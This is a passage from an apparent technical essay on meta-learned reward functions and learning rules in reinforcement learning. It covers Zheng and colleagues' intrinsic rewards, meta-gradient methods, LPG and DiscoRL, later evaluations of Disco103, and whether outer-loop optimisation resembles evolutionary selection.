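In another experiment in the 2009 paper, drinking water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 candidate reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based one gave less reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty. Performance depended a good deal on the size of this difference and peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents ate too rarely.

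In the 2010 paper's second experiment, a worm is at the end of one of three corridors, and after the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's location. Its planning model treats the current observation as all it needs to know, so it keeps expecting worms where it has found them before. With a fitness-based reward, agents got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while agents that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a little for eating and much more for doing things the agent had not done recently, and its agents ate about 409. This reward compensated for the flawed model without improving it. A good reward function therefore depends on the particular learner as well as the world, and a better planner would presumably have needed a different one.

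Engineers were adding extra rewards to help agents learn well before this work. The standard kind, *shaping rewards*, can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but Singh and colleagues point out that their influence fades as learning continues. An agent that has to explore throughout its lifetime needs a reward that keeps affecting its behavior.

Trying every candidate works when a reward function consists of seven numbers that can each take a handful of values, but a neural network has too many possible parameter settings to try them all.

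### One lifetime, two sets of parameters

One can also calculate which small change to the reward function would help, instead of trying everything. A method published in 2010 did this for agents that plan by looking ahead and do not learn. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended it to agents that learn. The formula for an agent's learning step includes the reward, so one can differentiate the agent's new parameters with respect to η, the parameters of the reward function.

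Their agent receives the task's own reward plus a learned bonus. After each batch of experience, the agent changes θ in the direction that raises the sum of the two, arriving at new parameters θ′. The method then changes η in the direction that raises the extrinsic reward alone, which it finds with the chain rule:

∇η J = ∇θ′ J × ∇η θ′

The first factor is the effect of the agent's new parameters on its extrinsic reward, and the second is the effect of the bonus on those parameters. Strictly, the first factor requires fresh experience with the new policy, but Zheng and colleagues save data by reusing the old experience and reweighting it to allow for the change in policy. Researchers call nested problems of this kind *bilevel*, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies both the planning method and this one as bilevel.

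On 15 Atari games, agents with the learned intrinsic reward scored higher than ordinary agents in every game, and by more than 10% in nine of them. Tuning may explain part of this advantage, because the researchers tried several values of two extra settings and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agents kept their defaults. The researchers did not tune for each task in a second set of experiments, in which simulated walking bodies received their extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. The intrinsic reward improved results in four of the five cases and worsened them in the fifth. Agents that learned from the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as those that learned from both rewards in three cases, worse in one, and better in one.

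But this method involves only one lifetime. The reward function and the policy change together on a single task, and the outer step optimizes return over no more than one episode. Because the agent starts as a beginner only once, the method never has to find a reward that would help a new agent learn. The agent therefore lacks the inheritance that the two-stage version of the history requirement calls for.

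### A two-action example

Zheng and colleagues (2020) restart the agent many times and keep only η between lifetimes. A small example, which can be worked out by hand, shows what this changes. An agent chooses between actions A and B, and picks A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The extrinsic reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, but the agent learns only from an intrinsic reward, which is η for A and 0 for B. In each lifetime it starts at θ = 0, takes one learning step, and then chooses again. The outer loop's objective is the expected extrinsic reward from that final choice, which equals the agent's probability of picking A. The learning rates for θ and η are both 4, and η starts at 0.

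The agent's expected intrinsic reward is ησ(θ). Its slope with respect to θ is ησ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which at θ = 0 is η/4. A step at a learning rate of 4 therefore takes the agent from 0 to θ′ = η. If η had been slightly larger, θ′ would have been larger by the same amount, so the derivative of θ′ with respect to η is 1. The meta-gradient is then

dJ/dη = σ(θ′)(1 − σ(θ′)) × 1

and the outer loop adds 4 times this number to η before the next lifetime.

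| Lifetime | η | θ before and after learning | Final probability of A | Meta-gradient | Next η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 0 → 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.123 | 2.28 |

All three agents begin at 50%, so none of them inherits a preference for A. The third reaches 86% because it learns from a better signal than the first did.

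In the second lifetime the intrinsic reward equals the extrinsic reward, so an agent that learned directly from the extrinsic reward would also have finished at 0.73. By the third lifetime the intrinsic reward works better than the extrinsic one because it exaggerates how good A is, which helps an agent that has only one step in which to learn. The right amount of exaggeration depends on the learner. If the agent's learning rate were 2 instead of 4, η would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

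Without a constraint, η would keep growing forever, though ever more slowly, because a larger η always helps a little. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by passing their reward function's output through a curve that flattens out at both ends.

### The full method

The reward function is a *recurrent* neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal record of earlier items. Each time the agent reaches a new state, the network receives the state, the action, the extrinsic reward and whether an episode has ended, and it outputs one number, the intrinsic reward. The record carries over from one episode to the next and covers the whole lifetime, so stepping onto a particular square can bring a reward in the first episode and a penalty in the hundredth.

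The agent is a separate, simpler network that keeps no such record. It maximizes

J_η(θ) = E[r₁ + γ̄r₂ + γ̄²r₃ + …]

where the r's are the intrinsic rewards within one episode and the discount γ̄ is 0.9. It does so by gradient ascent on θ. The extrinsic reward doesn't appear in this formula at all. It can reach the agent only by affecting what the reward network puts out.

To improve η, the outer loop needs the slope of the whole lifetime's extrinsic return. Write v(τ) for the extrinsic return an agent can expect over the rest of its lifetime, given its history τ so far, and q(τ, a) for the same thing if it takes action a next. Then v is the average of q over the agent's possible actions:

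v(τ) = Σ π(a|τ) q(τ, a)

A small change in η can alter v(τ) by changing the probabilities π or by changing the q's. The world's response to a given action doesn't depend on η, so any change in q must come from changes in v at the next step. That is the original problem again, one step later. Repeating the argument until the end of the lifetime removes the q terms one after another, and only the changes in the action probabilities remain. Some algebra then turns those into an average over the actions that agents really take, and the chain rule gives the result:

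∇η J = E[Σ G_t × ∇θ log π(a_t|s_t) × ∇η θ_t]

The sum runs over all the steps t in a lifetime. G_t is the extrinsic return from that step to the end of the lifetime. The middle factor is the direction in which θ would have to move to make the action taken at that step more likely. The last factor is how much θ would differ at that step if η had been slightly different. Together, these factors change η so that agents come to take more of the actions that led to high extrinsic return over the rest of their lifetime.

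In the second lifetime of the two-action example, the agent picks A with probability 0.73. If it picks A, the three factors are 1, 0.27 and 1, so their product is 0.27. If it picks B, the return is 0, so the product is also 0. The average product is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197, the slope in the table. A real outer loop doesn't have the formula, so it estimates the slope from samples like these.

The last factor is the expensive one. Every learning step depends on the parameters that the previous step produced, so the effect of η on a late θ runs through every update before it, and a lifetime can contain thousands. Zheng and colleagues follow the effect through only five updates at a time. That leaves the problem of rewards that pay off late. An agent that spends an episode investigating an unpromising object may gain nothing until many episodes afterward. So a second recurrent network, the *lifetime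 value function* V, learns to estimate how much extrinsic reward is still to come in the lifetime. The outer loop adds up the extrinsic rewards it has seen over n steps and uses V for the rest:

G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n} + γ^n V(τ_{t+n})

Here the rewards r are extrinsic, and the outer discount γ is 0.99. V learns from prediction errors, much as the agent in the hallway learned the value of a door. The outer loop can therefore give credit for a benefit that arrives long after the fifth update, if V predicts it.

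Training ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own task and its own randomly initialized agent. The outer loop averaged their meta-gradients and updated η 200,000 times. It made these updates before lifetimes had ended, so an agent's reward function kept shifting slightly while the agent was still learning from it. In the two-action example and in most pictures of evolution, by contrast, what the individual inherits is fixed at the start.

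### Four small worlds

Zheng and colleagues designed four grid worlds to test what kinds of knowledge a reward function could learn. In *Empty Rooms*, one square somewhere in four rooms is an invisible goal, which stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moves. The learned reward drew new agents toward places they had not yet visited. Once an agent had found the goal, the reward drew it straight back there instead, which makes sense because each lifetime had only one goal. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the extrinsic reward. They also learned faster than with a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen squares, which kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

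*Random ABC* is a small room with three objects. At the start of each lifetime of 50 episodes, object A gets a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Reaching an object ends the episode. Given these ranges, a sensible strategy is to avoid B, try A and C once each, and then stick with the better of the two. Agents trained with the learned reward came close to this. In one lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the rewards favored A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third, and penalized B throughout. The agent has no memory of earlier episodes apart from the changes they made to θ, so the reward network held the record of what the agent had tried.

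*Key-Box* adds a key, which the agent must pick up before it can open any of three boxes. The key itself gives no extrinsic reward, and everything changes position in every episode, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents that learned from the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, even though a lifetime lasted 5,000 episodes. Agents that learned from the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. Agents needed the key in every lifetime, so the reward function could encode its usefulness for later lifetimes, much as the best reward functions in Singh's experiments encoded the usefulness of opening boxes.

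In the last world, *Non-stationary ABC*, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, or the other way round, and the two values swap every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. An agent that has settled firmly on A adapts slowly when A turns bad, because it first has to unlearn a strong habit. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for choosing the object it currently preferred, while that object still gave the full extrinsic reward. The agent's choices became more varied, and it recovered quickly once the values changed. Agents with the other rewards took longer. The penalty could be timed this way because the swaps came at the same point in every lifetime and the recurrent network had a record of how much of the lifetime had passed, which would not have helped if the swaps had been irregular.

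These comparisons are less fair than they look, because the learned reward had long training on the same family of tasks, while the rival rewards used nothing from earlier lifetimes. The results show that a reward function can store this sort of knowledge and pass it to an agent that starts with no knowledge of the tasks, but not that learning a reward function is an efficient way to solve grid worlds.

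The researchers removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. A reward network that received only the current step, with no history, did badly. They also had the outer loop score agents by episode instead of by lifetime, which hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms. Their explanation is that trying an object that may be bad lowers the return of that episode, so an outer loop that scores only episodes penalizes trying it, even when the information is useful later.

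This second change is also useful for the feedback version of the history requirement, although Zheng and colleagues were not studying that requirement. Under that version, a feature must have persisted because of a particular effect. Researchers can rarely rerun an animal's evolution without the effect, but Zheng and colleagues did something close to that here. They kept the tasks and networks the same but stopped counting the later benefits of exploration, and reward functions that support exploration across episodes no longer developed properly. This is fairly direct evidence that the outer loop had produced those reward functions because of those benefits.

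### Other agents and other methods

A reward function influences an agent only through learning, so its effect is slow. Zheng and colleagues compared it with two methods that pass more of the agent on to new lifetimes. MAML gives each new agent starting parameters from which it should be able to learn the task in a few updates. RL² trains a single recurrent network over many lifetimes until it can adapt to a new task using its internal record. Agents of both kinds could already find their way around a grid at the start of a lifetime. On the original tasks, RL² did better than the learned reward, though agents with the learned reward eventually reached about the same level and outperformed MAML.

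The ranking changed when the researchers altered the agents. In one test they reversed the controls, so that the action for left moved the agent right and the action for up moved it down. MAML and RL² did poorly because they had largely carried over which actions to take. Agents trained with the learned reward did well because it rewards changes in the agent's situation, regardless of which action caused them. The learned reward also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves, which neither of the other methods can easily accommodate. Finally, it was still useful to agents that used Q-learning, although it had been developed entirely with agents that used a different learning rule.

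Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. They avoid claiming that a reward function is the best place to keep knowledge, a claim the RL² result would contradict. The transfer results do make the learned reward function look separate from the agents it developed with, since it can outlast them and serve others. These results also qualify the lesson of the worm experiment, because they suggest that a reward function tuned to one learner's limits may still be of some use to a different learner.

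### Later work

This work was all done in 2020, in grid worlds simple enough for a person to solve in minutes. Two obstacles made larger experiments difficult. First, the meta-gradient requires differentiating through learning steps that already contain derivatives, and the resulting second derivatives take a lot of computation. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, say that most methods for bilevel problems still either need these second derivatives or use a great deal of data. Their algorithm avoids second derivatives, and they prove that the number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Second, the 2018 form of the calculation works only for agents that learn by policy gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives an approximate update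 for the reward function that works for any reinforcement learning agent.

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, took the many-lifetimes design out of the grid. They treat each intrinsic reward as an action that the reward network samples, which lets them train the network by ordinary reinforcement learning without any meta-gradient. Their agents control a simulated robot arm that has to reach a point, close a door or press a button, and a lifetime is only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. In tests the reward network learned only whether the arm had succeeded. Even so, agents trained with its rewards succeeded more often than agents trained with detailed rewards that people had designed for these tasks. (The outer loop had used such detailed rewards during training, so the designers' work was not wasted.)

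The gains held up when the door or the button was in a new place, but largely disappeared when the kind of task was new. After training on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window or sweeping a puck off a table, the learned rewards helped fresh agents improve a little on five other kinds, but success rates were far lower than on the familiar ones. So the learned reward had captured what the training tasks had in common, as it should in theory, but the five unfamiliar tasks did not have enough in common with them.

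Policies trained with learned rewards have also run on physical robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a meta-gradient to learn a reward for walking. In simulation, the policy trained with this reward walked more steadily and used about 12% less energy than one trained with a hand-designed reward. They then ran the policy without further training on a real 35-kilogram Unitree G1 humanoid, which walked over flat rubber, scattered garbage and crawl pads. The robot crossed without falling in 90% of trials, and they attributed the falls in the rest to the hardware.

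This task is much harder than finding an invisible goal in an empty room, but the design is closer to the 2018 method in one respect. The reward function develops together with a single policy instead of being passed on to a series of untrained ones. The outer loop also evaluates the policy with a hand-designed reward and penalizes the learned reward for departing too far from it. The walking robot is good evidence that learned rewards work on hard problems, but the simulated robot arm is a better example of a history that resembles evolution followed by development.

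Other researchers have gone back to searching for reward functions without gradients, using far better methods than testing every candidate. In *ROOT* (2026), a group of cooperating AI agents proposes reward functions, observes how the trained robot behaves, and keeps a branching record of successes and failures to guide the next proposals. Policies trained this way in simulation worked on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The behavior is judged here by how well it matches a user's description, and survey participants preferred the results to those of rival methods.

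Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary algorithms to adjust how much each of three reward components (agency, novelty and reactivity) counts at different stages of a single agent's training. In a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, the best evolved schedule improved on the extrinsic reward alone by about 11%. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba expected the three components to follow an order modeled on biological development, but the search did not reproduce it. In both tasks tested, novelty came to dominate early training.

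## How the learning rule itself is learned

A learned reward affects the agent only through a learning rule, and in the work described so far people wrote that rule. The outer loop of Zheng and colleagues could make an unexplored square worth a point, but ordinary gradient ascent with a discount of 0.9 determined how that point changed the agent's behavior. An outer loop can instead adjust the learning rule and leave the task's reward unchanged. It then changes how strongly a reward affects the agent, how far back the credit for it reaches, and what the agent tries to predict.

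Changing even one setting can reverse what an agent learns to do. In the hallway with two doors, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 learns to go right. With a discount factor of 0.2, the right door is worth only 0.2, less than the left door's 0.3, so the agent learns to go left even though the rewards are the same.

### Tuning a hand-written rule

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let an outer loop tune the discount factor γ together with a second setting, λ, which also lies between 0 and 1. The second setting controls *bootstrapping*, in which the agent's own estimate of what comes next stands in for rewards it has not yet collected. The agent in the hallway bootstraps when it credits the right door with the estimated value of the chest. With λ at 0 the agent relies on its estimate for the very next situation, and with λ at 1 it waits for the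 actual rewards. Values in between blend the two:

g_t = r_{t+1} + γ(1 − λ)v(s_{t+1}) + γλg_{t+1}

Here g is the return the agent learns from, and v is its value estimate. Engineers normally choose γ and λ by trial and error before training and then keep them fixed.

Each round of the method uses two batches of experience. The agent learns from the first batch under the current γ and λ. The second batch is used to measure how well the updated agent performs, and the chain rule gives the direction in which changing γ and λ would have improved that performance. The researchers scored the second batch with a discount they had fixed themselves, so the outer loop could not improve the score by changing how it was calculated.

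In a small test, the rewards along a ten-step chain alternated between 0.1 and random noise averaging zero. The method learned a separate discount γ for each step, high where the reward was informative and low where it was noise. On 57 Atari games, it raised the median score from 211.9% to 292.9% of human level when play began from positions that human players had reached. The ordinary agent in this comparison already had a hand-tuned discount. When the games were started another way, the gain was smaller, from 257.1% to 287.6%.

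Changing γ during training makes the agent's value estimates out of date, because they describe the return under the old γ. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent the current settings as extra inputs. When they tuned γ without these inputs, the median was only 183%, worse than with no tuning.

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, extended the approach to every differentiable setting of the loss function. (An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy and a value function together.) Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, replaced the whole formula for g with a neural network. The network takes in a stretch of experience and outputs the number that the agent should move its estimates toward.

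The test used Catch, a game in which a paddle has to meet a falling pellet. The agent learned from fragments only three steps long, too short to connect an early move with the catch at the end. Perfect play therefore required some form of bootstrapping. The agent learned to play perfectly even though nobody had specified how the network should bootstrap.

All three methods work within a single lifetime, like the 2018 method for learning a reward, so no new agent inherits what the outer loop has found. This is partly an advantage for engineers, because the methods need no family of related tasks and no resets. But a bad rule can ruin the only agent there is, whereas with many lifetimes, a correction that comes too late for one agent can still help a later one. To reduce the risk of ruining the agent, Xu and colleagues chose to learn a target instead of an entire loss function, since an agent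 that always moves toward some target is less likely to diverge.

### Predictions with no preset meaning

The rule in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), does pass from one agent to the next. In the earlier methods, people decided that the agent should predict its return. An LPG agent instead outputs a list of 30 numbers, y, alongside its policy, and nobody specifies what the numbers stand for.

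A simplified hallway example shows how such numbers can acquire meaning. Suppose the agent outputs a single number y in each situation, and the rule supplies a target that y moves toward. If the target is the next reward plus 0.9 times the y of the next situation, y becomes a value estimate. If the target is 1 when a reward above 0.5 is one step away and 0 otherwise, y becomes a signal that a large reward is coming. The agent's network is the same in both cases, so the meaning of y depends on the rule. The outer loop shifts the rule toward targets that help agents get more reward.

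LPG is a recurrent network that runs backward over the agent's recent experience. At each step it takes in the reward, the discount, whether the episode ended, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and y for the current and the next situation. It has two outputs. One is a number π̂, which determines how much more or less likely the action should become, and the other is ŷ, the target for y. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

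Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇θ log π(a|s) − α ∇θ D(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are and α sets the weight of the predictions. The first term changes the agent's behavior. The second only pulls y toward its target, so y can affect behavior only if LPG makes use of it in computing π̂. An untrained LPG has no useful way of doing so, which makes the search hard. Training was very unstable until the researchers penalized extreme outputs and added a procedure that finds a suitable learning rate for each environment.

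LPG never receives the agent's observations or information about which actions the agent takes, so it can train agents in environments that look nothing like those it was trained in.

The outer loop used 15 toy environments. Some were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid, and others were chains in which the first choice determined a reward that arrived only at the end. LPG agents did better on most of these than agents trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The researchers also tested a version that learned only how to change the policy and used an ordinary value function. It did much worse than the full LPG, so learning what to predict accounted for much of LPG's success.

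To find out what y represented, the researchers trained a small network to predict the true value of a situation from y alone. At the agents' discount of 0.995, the network was almost as accurate as an ordinary value estimate. It could also recover values at lower discounts, which a single value estimate could not do well. The list y therefore resembled a set of value functions with different horizons. The researchers also found that two copies of y that started from different random numbers converged to nearly the same values. Standard value learning guarantees this convergence in simple settings, but LPG's design does not.

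The researchers then used LPG to train agents on Atari games, which had not been used to develop it. The agents beat human scores on 14 games, though LPG still performed worse than A2C overall. Performance on Atari improved as the number of toy environments grew, and the chains with delayed rewards helped especially.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, carried out the same program at a much larger scale. Their method is called DiscoRL. Its agents have five kinds of output, and the learned rule supplies the targets for three of them:

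| Output | What it contains | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| π | The probability of each action | The meta-network |
| y | Numbers about the current situation, with no preset meaning | The meta-network |
| z | Numbers about each possible action, with no preset meaning | The meta-network |
| q | The expected return of each action | A formula that people designed |
| p | The agent's policy one step later, given each action | The policy at that later step |

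The *meta-network* is the learned rule, and its weights are the meta-parameters η. Like LPG, it works backward through a stretch of experience, taking as input the rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's outputs. It also has a second recurrent part that carries information from one update to the next throughout the agent's lifetime, so the targets it sets can depend on how the agent's learning has gone so far.

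The agent changes θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

in which the hats mark the meta-network's targets and L_aux covers q and p. Where LPG gives a push to the one action that the agent took, DiscoRL sets a target for the whole policy.

Suppose that in the hallway the agent goes right with probability σ(θ), that θ starts at 0, and that the meta-network sets a target probability of 0.8. The slope of D(π̂, π) with respect to θ is the agent's probability minus the target, or 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.3, and the agent now goes right about 57% of the time. The outer loop then calculates how the return would have changed if the target had been slightly higher. Going right is worth 0.6 more than going left, so the slope of the return at the new θ is 0.6 × 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.15. Raising the target slightly raises θ by the same amount,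 so the slope with respect to the target is also about 0.15. Because this slope is positive, the outer loop changes η to produce a higher target in similar situations.

In full, the outer loop maximizes

J(η) = E_env E_θ[J(θ)]

where J(θ) is the expected return of an agent with parameters θ, and the averages run over environments and over agents at different points in their training. A standard actor-critic method estimates how changes in θ affect the return. The effect of η on θ comes from backpropagation through the agent's latest 20 updates, so credit for later benefits depends on estimates of future reward, as it did with the learned reward functions.

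For the first large run, 128 agents learned in parallel on 57 Atari games. Each agent produced a meta-gradient, and the outer loop averaged these into one change to the shared meta-network. Gradient sizes differ widely between games, so a few games would dominate a plain average. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) followed the same procedure on a smaller scale and rescaled each agent's contribution before averaging. Whether agents that share one rule in this way form a population under selection is a separate question.

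Each agent had a budget of 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, after which a reset replaced it with an untrained agent. The meta-network therefore had to work for new agents as well as for those with long experience. According to Gaspard, the best rule from the Atari run appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or roughly 34 billion in all. That amounts to between about 170 and 1,700 agent lifetimes, which is few by the standards of evolution.

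People fixed much of this by hand, including the training games, the agents' networks, the lengths of the lifetimes and the method by which the outer loop estimates returns. They also decided that a rule should take the form of targets, and they gave agents an action-value function with a conventional meaning. So the outer loop could discover new predictions but, unlike LPG, did not have to discover the idea of expected return. In this respect DiscoRL started with more human knowledge than LPG, and its results do not show that value functions are unnecessary.

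### Results on old and new games

Oh and colleagues call the rule from the Atari run Disco57. They tested it by fixing η and training new agents. On the 57 games, it scored an interquartile mean of 13.86, where random play is 0 and human play is 1. An interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results so that a few extreme games don't distort it. No rule designed by people had scored as high, including the one used by MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of its environment and plans with it.

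A rule could score well on these games by suiting their peculiarities, so results on other games are more informative. Disco57 was discovered without using ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, yet it outperformed the published methods there. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it used no game-specific knowledge, and its score would have placed third in a 2021 competition. These games differ from Atari games in their observations and actions. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters than the agents used to discover it.

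The researchers next added ProcGen and a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, DMLab-30, to the training environments. The resulting rule, Disco103, is named for its 103 training environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on other tests, reaching human level on Crafter and coming close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Discovering the rule took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips.

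When the researchers ran discovery on grid worlds instead, the resulting rule did far worse on Atari. This suggests that a strong general rule needs training environments with hard, varied problems, whereas the LPG experiments had given reason to hope that a few well-chosen toy worlds might be enough. It also means that what a rule learns depends heavily on the environments people choose for it.

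### What the agents learn to predict

Oh and colleagues examined the discovered predictions, y and z, in agents trained with Disco57. The predictions tended to spike shortly before large rewards and before changes in the policy's entropy, which is high when an agent picks actions almost at random and low when it strongly favors one. They carried more information about these events than the agent's policy or value estimates did. Both y and z concerned moderate timescales, whereas a value estimate adds up all expected future rewards.

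The meta-network uses the predictions to set the policy's targets, so they affect what the agent does next. This suggests that a spike before a reward is not just a by-product of training. The meta-network also uses later predictions to set targets for earlier ones, a form of bootstrapping that the outer loop developed for quantities people had not defined.

Two processes gave the predictions their content. The outer loop shaped how the meta-network calculates targets, and each agent then learned from experience which situations in its own game should get a high or a low number. Agents playing different games share the first process but not the second.

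### Tests of the released rule

Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, and in 2026 other researchers began to test it under conditions its makers had not studied. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined the record that the meta-network keeps through a lifetime. In one set of experiments, Luo multiplied every reward in Catch by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With its record intact, the rule trained good agents at every scale from one-thousandth to 1,000 times the usual reward. When Luo reset the record to zero after every update, agents no longer learned well from rewards smaller than usual.

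Luo also gave new agents the record from another agent's lifetime. The new agents received rewards a thousand times smaller than usual, and some of the donors had learned from rewards a thousand times larger. On a scale where perfect play is 1, agents with a mismatched record scored 0.53 if the record could keep changing and 0.02 if Luo restored the donor's version after every update. Agents whose donors had received rewards of the same size as theirs scored about 0.9 either way. The rule therefore depends on the record, which hurts performance when it reflects the wrong conditions and cannot adapt. In ordinary use, no part of the record passes to the next agent.

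In another experiment, Luo reversed the controls in Catch, and agents using Disco103 seemed to recover much better than agents using DQN, an older algorithm based on Q-learning. This was largely because the Disco103 agents discarded old data sooner, while the DQN agents were still learning from a large store of experience gathered before the reversal. With a store the same size as the Disco103 agents', the DQN agents did slightly better than them, and this advantage grew when Luo emptied the DQN agents' store at the moment of the reversal.

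All 30 of Luo's attempts to train agents on the full version of Pong stayed near the lowest possible score. Since Pong is among the 57 Atari games used to discover the rule, the fault probably lay in Luo's setup rather than in the rule itself. After a million interactions, the first layer of an agent's network produced no activity on a set of test images. The failure shows that a discovered rule needs a suitable agent, much as the best reward functions in the earlier experiments depended on the learner.

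Every environment in the discovery runs contained a single learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) places the agent beside a partner that is also learning, so its surroundings change in response to its own progress. In a navigation task, a team that included a Disco103 agent improved its return by 1.07 over a short training run. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. The partner's learning and the pair's adjustment to each other had hidden a decline in the agent itself. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook the comparison method, MAPPO (a version of the widely used PPO algorithm for teams), both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

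They also tested Disco103 in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO pairs had developed fixed habits that caused collisions with partners who did not share them. Disco103 agents collided less than half as often. A rule learned from single-player games can therefore be useful in games with other agents, although it does not account for how the agent's behavior will change what its partner learns.

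### Newer rules

Gaspard's experiment, the closest to a direct challenge, tested whether random neural networks can replace human-designed games in the discovery process. In each of 16 artificial games, one random network determines how the situation changes, another determines which action earns a penalty-free step, and a third scores the result. Gaspard screened the games so that agents would benefit from learning and trained a meta-network on them from scratch. Gaspard then used the resulting rule, GREMLIN, to train new agents on six human-designed games. Each figure below is the mean return of five agents, and higher is better.

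| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat Disco103 only on Breakout. More surprisingly, DQN, which is more than a decade old, beat Disco103 on four of the six games. But Gaspard's agents were small, trained for only 4 million steps, and received the Atari console's memory as a list of numbers instead of seeing the screen. Oh and colleagues trained large image-based agents for 200 million steps. The table therefore provides little evidence about which rule is better at full scale, though it shows that Disco103 is not the best choice everywhere.

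The untrained rule in the table has the same architecture as GREMLIN but random weights, and the agents it trained on the artificial games were no better than random players. GREMLIN closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on the same games. This is good evidence that the rule's ability to train agents came from the outer loop and not only from the meta-network's design. However, there was only one discovery run, and results varied widely between agents. In Space Invaders, three GREMLIN agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule.

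Other researchers have language models write the rules as computer code instead of using neural networks as rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) treats each candidate as a complete training procedure built around a loss function, and holds the agent's network and optimizer fixed so that candidates differ only in how the agent learns. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) start from working code for three standard algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. A language model first proposes changes to one component at a time and later to several together. Short training runs eliminate most of the candidates, and only the rest get full training.

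The evolved programs beat the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. Much of this improvement depended on weak starting points. When Li and colleagues began from stronger public versions of SAC, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6%. Most of the programs also evolved on the task used to test them, although some transferred to others. People can read the evolved programs, which is an advantage over DiscoRL. For example, 16 of the 17 SAC programs independently evolved a loss that is less sensitive to extreme errors. The exception, evolved for a simulated four-legged walker, barely improved, and its code helped explain why.

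Li and colleagues compare their programs with the algorithms they started from, not with Disco103. As of early December 2026, no newer rule appears to have beaten Disco103 in a direct comparison across a broad range of games, but few researchers could afford such a comparison at the scale of the original experiments.

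## Whether the outer loop counts as selection

A learned reward or learning rule has a long history, but the argument's second premise also requires that history to resemble evolution in the right way. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, argues that Darwin's framework applies wherever there is inheritance, variation, and differential reproduction or persistence, and that neural networks can qualify. A given outer loop may not have all of these. That depends on whether several versions of the reward function or rule exist at once and differ in success, whether the process keeps some and discards others because of that difference, and whether it copies the ones it keeps.

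### Searches that choose among rivals

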